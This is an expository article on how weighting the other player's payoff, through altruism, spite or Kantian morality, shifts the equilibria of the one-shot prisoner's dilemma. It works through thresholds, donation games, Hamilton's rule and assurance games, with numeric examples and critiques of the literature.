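# How altruism and spite change the equilibria of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma

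## The prisoner's dilemma and the weight a player puts on the other's payoff

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Game theorists usually analyse it for players who care only about their own payoff. A player may also want the other's payoff to be higher (altruism) or lower (spite). Altruism can change a player's best choice, and with it the equilibrium, but the effect depends on the payoffs. The same moderate altruism can make cooperation the best choice in one dilemma, make each player's best choice in another be to match what the other does, and in a third let one player gain by defecting while the other cooperates out of concern. Spite only gives players more reason to defect, so mutual defection remains the equilibrium.

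In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Tanya and Cinque sit in separate cells after a bank robbery, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both receive token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent is cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing is defecting. The game is one-shot, meaning they play it only once, so neither can reward or punish the other in a later round.

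Four numbers describe any such game. A player receives T for defecting on a cooperator, R when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S for cooperating with a defector, with T above R above P above S. These are material payoffs, meaning what a player receives in money, years of freedom or offspring before any concern for the other player comes in. With T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0 (the 5-4-2-0 game), the table looks like this, the row player's payoff standing first in each cell:

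| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 4 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defecting is a dominant action because it is the best response in both cases. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, where each player gets 2, although each would get 4 if both cooperated.

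Players can also choose at random. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other indifferent between the two actions. In Matching Pennies, for example, each player shows heads half the time. The 5-4-2-0 game has no such equilibrium. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row's expected payoff is 4q from cooperating and 5q + 2(1 − q) from defecting. Defecting is better by 2 − q, which is always at least 1, so no value of q makes Row indifferent.

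### Weighting the other player's payoff

The simplest way to represent concern for the other player is to add a multiple of the other's material payoff to one's own:

weighted payoff = own material payoff + w × the other's material payoff

The weight w is how much a player values a dollar for the other player relative to a dollar for themselves. At w = 1 the player values the two equally, and at w = 1/2 the player values the other's dollar half as much. At w = 0 the player is selfish. At w = −1/2 the player is spiteful and would give up as much as 50 cents to take a dollar away from the other.

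Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, points out that the formula is the same as giving weight 1 − w to one's own payoff and weight w to the two players' total. As w rises from 0 to 1, the player moves from pure self-interest to maximising the total. Fasoulakis, Bakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *On Altruism and Spite in Bimatrix Games*, give the matching version for spite, in which the player values both their own payoff and the amount by which it exceeds the other's. At w = −1/2, these each get a weight of one half.

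Applying the formula to the four outcomes gives the weighted game. These are the row player's entries:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R + wR = (1 + w)R | S + wT |
| **Defect** | T + wS | P + wP = (1 + w)P |

The two players' payoffs differ only in the off-diagonal cells, where one player cooperates and the other defects. The cooperator still receives S, but now also gets some satisfaction from the defector's T, or some annoyance if w is negative.

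### The two thresholds

How large must w be before cooperating becomes a best response? Against a cooperator, the player compares (1 + w)R with T + wS. Cooperating is a best response when

R + wR ≥ T + wS
w(R − S) ≥ T − R
w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Against a defector the comparison is between S + wT and (1 + w)P, and cooperating is a best response when

S + wT ≥ P + wP
w(T − P) ≥ P − S
w ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

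Each threshold is the payoff a player gives up by cooperating instead of defecting, divided by the other player's gain. Against a cooperator, the player gives up T − R and raises the other's payoff from S to R. Against a defector, the player gives up P − S and the other gains T − P. T − R is called the temptation to defect on someone who cooperates, and P − S is called the fear of cooperating with someone who defects. All of these differences are positive, so both thresholds are positive, and a selfish or spiteful player reaches neither.

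In the 5-4-2-0 game, the threshold is 1/4 against a cooperator and 2/3 against a defector. In the 6-4-1-0 game (T = 6, R = 4, P = 1, S = 0), the order reverses, with thresholds of 1/2 against a cooperator and 1/5 against a defector.

Which threshold is lower depends on whether fear (P − S) or temptation (T − R) is larger. If fear is larger, a player gives up less by cooperating against a cooperator than against a defector. Cooperating also benefits the other player more, because R − S equals (R − P) plus fear, while T − P equals (R − P) plus temptation. Each threshold is the player's loss divided by the other player's gain, so the threshold against a cooperator is lower. If temptation is larger, both comparisons reverse and the threshold against a defector is lower. If the two are equal, the thresholds are equal. Since T − R < P − S rearranges to T + S < R + P, fear is larger when the two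 players' payoffs from one defecting alone add up to less than R + P.

The order of the thresholds determines how a player whose weight lies between them behaves. When fear exceeds temptation, such a player wants to match the other's choice. Two such players are in an assurance game, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. When temptation exceeds fear, the player wants to do the opposite of the other, as in Chicken. In both cases, the gain from defecting is positive against one action and negative against the other, so a player is indifferent at some probability that the other cooperates. This creates a mixed equilibrium, which the original dilemma lacked.

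In *Empathy in Bimatrix Games*, Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine (2017) derive the threshold against a cooperator to prove, correctly, that an action dominated in the original game need not stay dominated once players weigh each other's payoffs. Their further claim that weights above the threshold select the outcome with the highest social welfare is too strong, because such weights make mutual cooperation an equilibrium but not necessarily the only one. In the 5-4-2-0 game, a shared weight of 1/2 exceeds the threshold of 1/4, but a player facing a defector still gets a weighted payoff of 3 by defecting and 2.5 by cooperating, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

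### Common interest and conflict

When both players have the same weight, the weighted game separates into two simpler ones. A player's own payoff is always half the sum of the two payoffs plus half the difference between them, and the other's payoff is half the sum minus half the difference. Adding w times the second expression to the first gives

weighted payoff = (1 + w) × (own + other)/2 + (1 − w) × (own − other)/2.

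The half-sum is the same for both players, so on its own it would be a game of pure common interest. One player's half-difference is the negative of the other's, so that part is a zero-sum game of pure conflict. Fasoulakis and colleagues state this split for any two-player game with finitely many actions and for weights from −1 to 1. At w = 1 only the common-interest part is left, at w = −1 only the zero-sum part is left, and at w = 0 the ordinary game contains both at full size.

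For the row player in the 5-4-2-0 game the parts are these:

| Outcome | Own payoff | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Row cooperates, Column defects | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Row defects, Column cooperates | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the zero-sum part, defecting is better than cooperating by 2.5 (in general, half of T − S) whatever Column does. In the common-interest part, cooperating is better by 1.5 against a cooperator and by 0.5 against a defector. A selfish player adds the two parts unchanged, so defecting is better overall whatever Column does. Altruism multiplies the common-interest part by more than 1 and the zero-sum part by less than 1. At w = 1/4, the threshold found above, the two advantages are equal against a cooperator, at 1.875 each. A negative weight scales up the zero-sum part and scales down the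 common-interest part.

The split also explains why altruism does not have a single effect. The conflict part favours defection equally whether the other player cooperates or defects, so any difference between the thresholds must come from the common-interest part. It depends on whether cooperating adds more to the total when the other cooperates or when the other defects. In the 6-4-1-0 game, it adds more when the other defects. In some dilemmas, the total is larger when one player exploits the other than when both cooperate, so two players who value each other's payoff as highly as their own will still not both cooperate.

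### Edgeworth and Brew

The formula is much older than the prisoner's dilemma. In *Mathematical Psychics*, the economist Francis Edgeworth (1881) held that there were any number of intermediate positions between pure egoism and pure utilitarianism, in which another person's happiness "counts for a fraction". In a footnote on bargaining, he supposed that one party, whose own utility is P and whose partner's is Π, maximises P + λΠ, where λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy". The partner has a separate coefficient, μ. Edgeworth found that as the coefficients rise, the range of contracts the two could settle on narrows towards the arrangement with the greatest total utility. He described this as utilitarianism becoming "more pure". Both parties must consent to the result of a bargain, but the prisoner's dilemma has no such requirement, and more sympathy does not always bring its players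 closer to the greatest total.

In *An Altruism Parameter for Prisoner's Dilemma*, J. S. Brew (1973) applied the formula to this game by adding to each player's payoffs the opponent's payoffs multiplied by an "altruism parameter". Brew used this to derive measures of how much conflict a given dilemma contains, estimate how the parameter is distributed among players, and predict what happens when players' altruism changes as they interact. Brew judged the results broadly consistent with the experiments of Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, but described the attitude behind the parameter as loosely defined.

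### Do the payoffs already include altruism?

Many game theorists would object to putting a weight on the other player's payoff, because they hold that a player's own payoff already reflects everything she cares about. In their view, if Tanya's concern for Cinque is strong enough to keep her silent, her payoffs should have included it from the start, and the game was never a prisoner's dilemma.

In *Game Theory*, Ken Binmore (2007) infers payoffs from choices, an approach economists call revealed preference. If a player called Alice would defect knowing that Bob had cooperated, Binmore gives her a higher payoff for defecting than for cooperating in that case. If she would also defect knowing that Bob had defected, he does the same there, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Defection is dominant because the payoffs were assigned to match her choices. An Alice who would not defect on a cooperating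 Bob "wouldn't be playing the Prisoner's Dilemma". Binmore complains that attempts to rescue cooperation typically analyse the wrong game, even if they analyse it correctly.

This is right as a point about definitions, but it concerns a different table of payoffs. In Binmore's own simple version of the game, Alice and Bob can each either give the other $2 or pocket $1. In dollars, T is 3, R is 2, P is 1 and S is 0. Binmore treats these dollars as utilities only on the assumption that the two care about nothing but money, just as the prosecutor's story stipulates that both prisoners care much more about their own freedom than about each other's welfare. Without that assumption, the dollar payoffs stay the same, but the utilities, which represent what Alice and Bob want all things considered, change. T, R, P and S belong to the dollar table, and the weighted game is the table of utilities,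 so altruists can face a prisoner's dilemma in material payoffs without facing one in utilities. Which game they do face has to be worked out. Binmore does this for relatives in *Game Theory*, where he weights their payoffs by kinship and finds that the dilemma becomes Chicken for a brother and sister and a "Prisoner's Delight", with cooperation dominant, for identical twins.

Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, uses Binmore's own distinction between modelling a game and analysing it. Modelling means specifying the players' payoffs, actions and information, and all the players' motives are taken into account at this stage. Analysing means working out what the players will do, with the payoffs held fixed. Choosing the weight w is part of modelling. Lehtinen agrees with Binmore that players should defect if their utilities really are those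 of a prisoner's dilemma, but rejects Binmore's argument for this. Lehtinen argues that players never get to choose among all four outcomes, so their choices in the game cannot define their payoffs, and that asking what Alice would do if she already knew Bob's move puts her in a different situation from the one she is in. Lehtinen considers the ordinary dominance argument sufficient, because the payoffs represent the players' preferences and defecting serves those preferences better whatever the other player does.

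The objection is still right on two points. Altruism can't make cooperation rational in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are utilities, because nothing can. And if Alice's payoffs already include her feelings for Bob, adding w times Bob's payoff counts those feelings twice. Weighting utilities is also a problem because their unit is arbitrary. Doubling all of Bob's numbers would leave his preferences unchanged but double the effect of Alice's weight. The weight w has a definite meaning only when both players' payoffs are measured in a common unit, such as dollars or years in prison.

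In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) accepts that people care about others and thinks most will make small sacrifices even for strangers, but criticises economists who watch inexperienced subjects cooperate and then fit a utility function to their behaviour. With enough parameters, some function will fit any consistent behaviour, so the exercise is a tautology unless the fitted function predicts what people do in new situations. The weight w can be misused in the same way. If the only evidence that Alice has a weight of 1/2 is that she cooperated, the weight does not explain her cooperation.

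## Paying a cost to benefit the other: a single threshold, and the case of relatives

In the donation game, each player chooses whether to pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Paying is cooperating, and not paying is defecting. With b = 3 and c = 1, T is 3, R is 2, P is 0 and S is −1:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

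Whatever the other player does, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b. Temptation and fear therefore both equal c, and the two thresholds are the same number, c/b, which is 1/3 in this game. The row player's weighted payoffs just below, at and above that number are:

| Outcome | w = 1/4 | w = 1/3 | w = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2.5 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Row defects, Column cooperates | 2.75 | 2.67 | 2.5 |
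| Row cooperates, Column defects | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At w = 1/4, defecting is better by 0.25 whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. At w = 1/2, cooperating is better by 0.5 whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. At w = 1/3, neither player's choice affects that player's own weighted payoff, so all four outcomes are equilibria, as is every pair of mixed strategies.

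Cooperating changes a player's weighted payoff by wb − c whether the other player cooperates or defects, so the expected change is also wb − c, however likely the other player is to cooperate. Row can therefore choose without guessing what Column will do or how altruistic Column is. Row cannot affect Column's choice but still cares a great deal about it. At w = 1/3, Row's weighted payoff is 2.67 if Column cooperates and 0 if Column defects.

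Altruism has no effect in this game below a threshold and its full effect above it. Two players with a weight of 0.3 get 0 each, as selfish players do, while two players with a weight of 0.34 get 2 each.

Any prisoner's dilemma in which fear equals temptation is a donation game with a constant added to every payoff. In Binmore's dollar game, for example, b = 2 and c = 1, so the threshold is 1/2.

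### The selfishness level

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) use a different scale to measure how much altruism a game requires. They increase each player's payoff by α times the total of all players' payoffs, including the player's own. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

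They calculate it for a donation game with n players, in which each cooperator pays c and gives b to every one of the others. When everyone cooperates, a player who switches to defecting saves c. The other players lose b(n − 1) between them, so the total falls by b(n − 1) − c. The switch stops being worthwhile once α times the fall in the total is at least c, so the selfishness level is

c / (b(n − 1) − c).

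For two players with b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for α is 1/2. It is larger than the threshold of 1/3 for w only because α multiplies a total that includes the player's own payoff. The player maximises own + α(own + other), which equals (1 + α) × own + α × other. Dividing by 1 + α does not change the player's choices and gives own + α/(1 + α) × other. So w = α/(1 + α), and α = 1/2 corresponds to w = 1/3.

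Apt and Schäfer also convert their measure to three other scales that researchers use. The same degree of concern corresponds to a weight of 1/2 on the average payoff, 1/3 on the total payoff, or 1/4 on the other player's payoff, with the remaining weight on the player's own payoff. Degrees of altruism from different papers therefore can't be compared until they are on the same scale.

The n-player threshold falls as the group grows, provided each new member brings an extra benefit. With b = 3 and c = 1, four players need an α of only 1/8, or a w of 1/9, because the same cost helps three people. In a public goods game, players contribute to a pool, which is multiplied by m and shared equally. Apt and Schäfer find that the selfishness level of this game is (1 − m/n)/(m − 1). With m = 2, the level rises from 1/2 for four players to 4/5 for ten, because contributors get back a smaller share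 of their own money in a larger group. The corresponding values of w are 1/3 and 4/9.

Outside the donation game, a low selfishness level does not guarantee cooperation. In the 5-4-2-0 game, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 1 and lowers the total from 8 to 5, so the selfishness level is 1/3. This converts to w = 1/4, the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium until w reaches 2/3.

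### Hamilton's rule

If the payoffs are offspring and w is the genetic relatedness r between the players, the condition wb > c becomes rb > c. This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton proposed in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives at a cost to themselves. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins. With b = 3 and c = 1, the rule predicts that full siblings help each other and half-siblings do not. Cousins would help only if the benefit were more than eight times the cost.

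Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread, while the weighted game describes what a player prefers. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, show why the two agree in the donation game. In their model, organisms inherit either cooperation or defection and meet in pairs. They define r as the probability that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator, minus the probability that a defector's partner is one. A cooperator's chance of receiving b is therefore higher than a defector's by r, and cooperators always lose c, so the average payoff to cooperators minus that to defectors is rb − c. Cooperation spreads if this difference is positive and dies out if it is negative.

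Suppose a gene for cooperating is rare and the players are full siblings. Half of the cooperators have a cooperating sibling, so their average payoff is 3 × 1/2 − 1 = 0.5. Almost all defectors have a defecting sibling, so their average payoff is close to 0. The gene therefore spreads, even though the animals in the model have no preferences. An observer could predict this result by treating each animal as a player who adds half of its sibling's payoff to its own. Biologists call this sum inclusive fitness.

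Hamilton's own definition of inclusive fitness left out the help an animal receives and counted only the effects of its own action, so cooperating was worth rb − c and defecting was worth 0. Adding r times the relative's whole payoff counts some effects twice. Okasha and Martens point out that this is harmless, because the extra amount is the same whether the animal cooperates or defects. They also show that the animals could appear to be maximising at least one other quantity, which predicts the same behaviour in the donation game. Biologists have disagreed about which quantity is right for other games.

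### Games between relatives

The biologist John Maynard Smith conjectured that inclusive fitness would predict how relatives evolve to behave in any game, including games in which the effect of one animal's action depends on what the other does. Bergstrom (2000), in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, describes how Alan Grafen refuted this in 1979 with the hawk-dove game, in which two animals either fight over a resource or back down. Grafen's point was that an animal with an inherited strategy meets that same strategy in its relatives more often than it would in the population at large. A rare new strategy should therefore be judged by

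r × (its payoff against itself) + (1 − r) × (its payoff against the common strategy).

W. G. S. Hines and Maynard Smith accepted the argument in the same year and called this quantity personal fitness. Bergstrom explains that inclusive fitness counts the help an animal gives to relatives, while personal fitness counts the help it receives from them.

The two measures give different predictions for the 5-4-2-0 game. Suppose everyone cooperates and r is 0.3. A player who adds 0.3 of the other's payoff to their own gets 5.2 by cooperating with a cooperator and 5 by defecting, so inclusive fitness predicts that cooperation will last. But carriers of a rare gene for defecting would meet another defector 30% of the time and a cooperator 70% of the time. They would get 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1 on average, while the cooperators get 4, so defection would spread.

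Adding a relative's payoff can still be the right calculation when mutations change behaviour only slightly, as some will if genes can set a probability of cooperating. Milchtaich's theorem for such cases states that a strategy is evolutionarily stable in the weighted game exactly when it earns more than any nearby strategy would earn against an opponent who copies that nearby strategy with probability r. In the example above, a mutant that defects 10% of the time averages 3.98 and dies out, although one that always defects averages 4.1 and spreads. Inclusive fitness correctly predicts that cooperation resists small changes like the first, and Grafen's measure correctly predicts that the second mutant spreads.

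It also matters whether relatives are in different roles. Bergstrom considers siblings in which one gene controls behaviour as the older sibling and a separate, unlinked gene controls behaviour as the younger. A new gene that makes older siblings defect doesn't change how younger ones behave, so an older sibling who defects because of it never faces a younger one who does the same. The gene can still harm copies of itself in the younger sibling, and inclusive fitness counts this harm. In this case, inclusive fitness gives the right equilibria for any payoffs. If a single gene controls behaviour in both roles, the right measure is in general a version of Grafen's.

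*Comparative statics of games between relatives* (Milchtaich, 2006) shows that two animals maximising inclusive fitness could, in theory, both end up worse off than if each had maximised its own personal fitness. This cannot happen if their strategies are evolutionarily stable, since closer relatedness can then only come with higher personal payoffs. The outcome is therefore unlikely to occur in nature.

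Defenders of Hamilton's rule reply that it can be made to hold in every game. *Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* shows that any symmetric game can be rewritten as an additive one, like the donation game, without changing how selection acts, if the new payoffs can vary with how common each strategy is. In the 5-4-2-0 game, cooperating costs 1 and gives 4 against a cooperator, but costs 2 and gives 3 against a defector. The average cost and benefit therefore change as cooperation spreads, so there is no longer a fixed c/b to compare with r.

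### "What if we both did this?"

Grafen's formula can also describe a person's motives. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, define a player who gives weight 1 − k to their actual material payoff and weight k to the payoff they would get if the other player did the same as them. They call k the degree of morality. At k = 0 the player is selfish, and at k = 1 the player asks only which action would be best if both took it, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's categorical imperative. The row player's entries in the prisoner's dilemma become:

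| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R | (1 − k)S + kR |
| **Defect** | (1 − k)T + kP | P |

When choosing between the two actions, this player cooperates with a cooperator if k is at least (T − R)/(T − P), and with a defector if k is at least (P − S)/(R − S). The numerators are the same as for an altruist, but the denominators are swapped. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) explains the difference for a player thinking of defecting on a cooperator. An altruist considers the other's loss, R − S, while a moralist considers how much less a defector would get if both defected, T − P.

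In the donation game both of these amounts equal b, so the altruist and the moralist have the same threshold. In the other two games they do not:

| Game | Altruist, against a cooperator | Altruist, against a defector | Moralist, against a cooperator | Moralist, against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5-4-2-0 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 6-4-1-0 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/4 |

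Whenever fear and temptation differ, the moralist's thresholds lie between the altruist's, so a moralist's choice depends on what the other does over a smaller range of weights. In the 5-4-2-0 game, an altruist with a weight of 0.6 who expects the other to defect gets 3.2 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. A moralist with the same weight gets 2 by defecting and 2.4 by cooperating. The moralist cooperates whatever the other does, while two altruists with this weight could remain in mutual defection.

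These thresholds need a correction if players can randomise and temptation exceeds fear. An altruist who randomises is indifferent between the two actions, but a moralist can strictly prefer a mixture, because they imagine the other player using the same probabilities. In the 6-4-1-0 game with k = 0.45, a moralist facing a cooperator gets 4 by cooperating, 3.75 by defecting and about 4.02 by cooperating 78% of the time. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, although k is above (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/5. The 2017 paper gives this threshold for every prisoner's dilemma, but the 2013 paper has the correct result for this case. In equilibria where both players use the same strategy, moralists always defect up to the altruist's lower threshold, here 1/5, and always cooperate from the altruist's upper threshold, here 1/2. In between, they cooperate with a probability that rises with k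 and is one half at k = 1/3.

Alger and Weibull argue that evolution favours the moralist over the altruist when players can't observe each other's preferences. They assume that people with similar preferences meet more often than they would by chance, and call the size of this tendency the index of assortativity. It is 1/2 for siblings and 0 if people meet at random. Grafen's formula, with the index in place of r, then gives a rare mutant's average payoff. A moralist whose k equals the index already maximises that formula, so no rare mutant can do better than a population of such moralists.

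Selfish people can still persist under this result, because evolution acts on preferences only through the behaviour they produce. A selfish player and a weakly moral one both defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, this holds as long as the moral player's index is below 1/3, so selection does not favour one over the other.

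## When fear exceeds temptation: two equilibria

Altruists in the donation game can ignore each other's choices. In the 5-4-2-0 game this depends on their weight, because the threshold is 1/4 against a cooperator and 2/3 against a defector. Suppose both players have the same weight and know it. Below 1/4 defecting is dominant, and above 2/3 cooperating is dominant. In between, each player wants to do whatever the other does. At w = 1/2 the weighted payoffs are:

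| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 6, 6 | 2.5, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 2.5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Column faces the same comparison, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the players are in an assurance game.

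Both players prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each a material payoff of 4 instead of 2. Moderate altruism has made it an equilibrium without removing the mutual defection equilibrium.

### How sure a player has to be

Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. If the other does cooperate, cooperating is better than defecting by w(R − S) − (T − R), which is 1 at w = 1/2. If the other defects, cooperating is worse by (P − S) − w(T − P), which is 0.5. A player is indifferent when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

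q[w(R − S) − (T − R)] = (1 − q)[(P − S) − w(T − P)]

Solving for q gives

q = (P − S − w(T − P)) / ((1 + w)((P − S) − (T − R))).

In the 5-4-2-0 game, this threshold is (2 − 3w)/(1 + w), or 1/3 at w = 1/2. A player should then cooperate if they think the other is more than 1/3 likely to cooperate, and defect if they think it less likely. If each player cooperates with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing, so this is a third, mixed equilibrium.

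When both players cooperate with probability q, each gets an average material payoff of 4q² + 5q(1 − q) + 2(1 − q)², which simplifies to 2 + q + q². The mixed equilibrium changes with the weight as follows:

| Weight | Probability of cooperating | Average material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 3.31 |
| 3/7 | 1/2 | 2.75 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 2.44 |
| 3/5 | 1/8 | 2.14 |

More altruistic players cooperate less in this equilibrium and end up with less, because each player's probability of cooperating, q, has to leave the other player indifferent between cooperating and defecting. When the weight rises from 1/3 to 1/2, cooperating becomes more attractive at any q. In an assurance game, cooperating is less attractive when the other player is less likely to cooperate, so q has to fall to restore indifference.

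The same number makes more sense as the confidence a player needs that the other will cooperate. At w = 1/3, a player must be 75% sure before cooperating is worthwhile, while at w = 1/2, 33% is enough. Greater altruism therefore reduces the confidence players need, and it lowers cooperation only if they are exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

The formula for q describes an equilibrium only for weights from w = 1/4 to w = 2/3. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2021) derives it and correctly shows that q falls as altruism rises when fear exceeds temptation. But the paper reverses the outcomes outside this range, concluding that cooperation is certain below it and defection is certain above it. At w = 1/4, q reaches 1 and the mixed equilibrium merges with mutual cooperation. Below that weight both disappear, leaving only mutual defection. At w = 2/3, q reaches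 0 and the mixed equilibrium merges with mutual defection. Above that weight only mutual cooperation is left.

### Harmful altruism needs an unstable equilibrium

The mixed equilibrium is also unstable, because any small change in both players' probability of cooperating pushes them further from it and towards one of the pure equilibria. At w = 1/2, the equilibrium probability is 1/3. If both players' probability rises to 0.4, cooperating gives 3.9 and defecting gives 3.8, so each has a reason to cooperate more often. If it falls to 0.3, defecting is better by 0.05, so each has a reason to cooperate less.

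Milchtaich proves a theorem linking this instability to the perverse effect of altruism. It covers symmetric games in which all players have the same weight and the equilibrium strategy changes gradually as that weight gradually rises. The players' material payoffs rise if the strategies along the way are stable and fall if they are "definitely unstable". In a game with two actions, a mixed equilibrium is definitely unstable if every other strategy does worse when the equilibrium strategy replaces it against itself, that is, if it earns more against itself than the equilibrium strategy earns against it. The mixed equilibrium of the 5-4-2-0 game meets this condition at every weight between 1/4 and 2/3. In symmetric two-player games with two actions, the sign of R + P − T − S determines whether the mixed equilibrium is unstable and its payoff falls as altruism rises. Both are true when the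 sign is positive, as it is here, since 4 + 2 − 5 − 0 = 1.

In the mixed equilibrium of the 5-4-2-0 game, altruists get 2 + q + q² each, which is never less than the 2 that selfish players get. With other payoffs, altruists can do worse than selfish players. If P is 3 instead of 2, two players with a weight of 0.9 cooperate about 32% of the time in the mixed equilibrium and get 2.88 each, while two selfish players get 3 each.

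Milchtaich concludes that altruism is unlikely to hurt a group whose members tend to move away from unstable equilibria. This is reasonable for gradual changes, but the theorem follows a single equilibrium as the weight changes and doesn't compare different ones. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable at w = 1/3 and at w = 1/2, so a pair with the lower weight may cooperate and get 4 each while a pair with the higher weight defects and gets 2 each. The less altruistic pair does better because its members expect each other to cooperate.

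### The safer choice

Suppose a player has no idea what the other will do and treats cooperation and defection as equally likely. In a symmetric game with two pure equilibria, game theorists call the action that is better against this even chance risk-dominant. It is the safer choice in the sense that it needs less confidence about the other player. Cooperating is risk-dominant when

(1 + w)R + S + wT > T + wS + (1 + w)P,

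which rearranges to

w > (T − R + P − S)/(T + R − P − S).

The numerator is the total a player gives up by cooperating in the two cases, and the denominator is the total the other player gains. When the two thresholds differ, the result lies between them. In the 5-4-2-0 game, it is 3/7, or about 0.43. At that weight, q in the mixed equilibrium is one half.

If the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating gives 3.5 on average and defecting gives 3.83 at w = 1/3. At w = 1/2, cooperating gives 4.25 and defecting gives 4. When w is between 1/4 and 3/7, both players prefer the equilibrium of mutual cooperation, but cooperating is the riskier choice. When w is between 3/7 and 2/3, cooperating is the safer choice, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

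If players always settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium, more altruism could never lower their material payoff in this game, which would be 2 at every weight below 3/7 and 4 at every weight above it. This agrees with a second theorem of Milchtaich's, which allows large jumps in the weight but applies only to strategies that pass the stability test against every alternative, however different. A strategy passes if it does better than the alternative against an opponent who may be using either, as long as the opponent is at least as likely to use the strategy as the alternative. In the 5-4-2-0 game, defecting passes below 3/7 and cooperating passes above it.

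But the definition of equilibrium doesn't require players to start from an even chance. Two players with a weight of 1/2 who have seen many people defect may each put the other's chance of cooperating at 20%. Both then defect, which confirms their pessimism.

### Sen's assurance problem

Amartya Sen distinguished the prisoner's dilemma from a problem of assurance in the 1960s, in a paper on how much a society should save (*Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, 1967). Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, sets out the two games. In the "isolation paradox", a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. In the "assurance problem", a player does better by cooperating if all the others cooperate, and otherwise by defecting. Universal defection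 is an equilibrium of both games, but universal cooperation is an equilibrium only of the assurance problem.

Sen's *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974) argues that moral concern can give people the preferences of the assurance game instead of those of the dilemma. The weighted 5-4-2-0 game is an example, but the concern has to be strong enough. Players with a weight of 0.2 care about each other and still find defecting dominant. Martins's *Rules, Social Ontology and Collective Identity* (2009) makes the same point about altruism in general, arguing that people with altruistic goals may still rank the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. A player in the weighted game also doesn't need complete assurance that the other will cooperate, since the confidence required falls from certainty at w = 1/4 to none at w = 2/3.

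In the prisoners' story in Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2015), two silent prisoners serve one year each, and two who confess serve five each. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Amadae describes an "Assurance Seeker", who would stay silent if sure that the partner would too, but confesses for fear of serving ten years alone. Amadae doesn't specify how much this character cares about the partner, but altruism could produce the same attitude. Measured in years lost, temptation is 1 and fear is 5, so the thresholds are 1/9 and 1, with a wide range between them that has two equilibria. A prisoner who minds a year of the partner's sentence a quarter as much as a year of their own is an assurance seeker, and needs to be 75% sure of the partner's silence to stay silent too.

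Like altruism, a dislike of unequal outcomes can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. So can a warm glow, the satisfaction of having cooperated whatever it achieves. In the 5-4-2-0 game, a selfish player gives up 1 by cooperating with a cooperator and 2 by cooperating with a defector, so a warm glow worth 1.5 would produce an assurance game. Hammond discusses warm glow and also suggests that people may value a rule more when everyone follows it. In a large population, one person's choice hardly changes how many people follow the rule, so defecting can remain dominant unless the rule's value jumps when everyone follows it. This is less of a problem with two players, because each choice decides whether half the group follows the rule.

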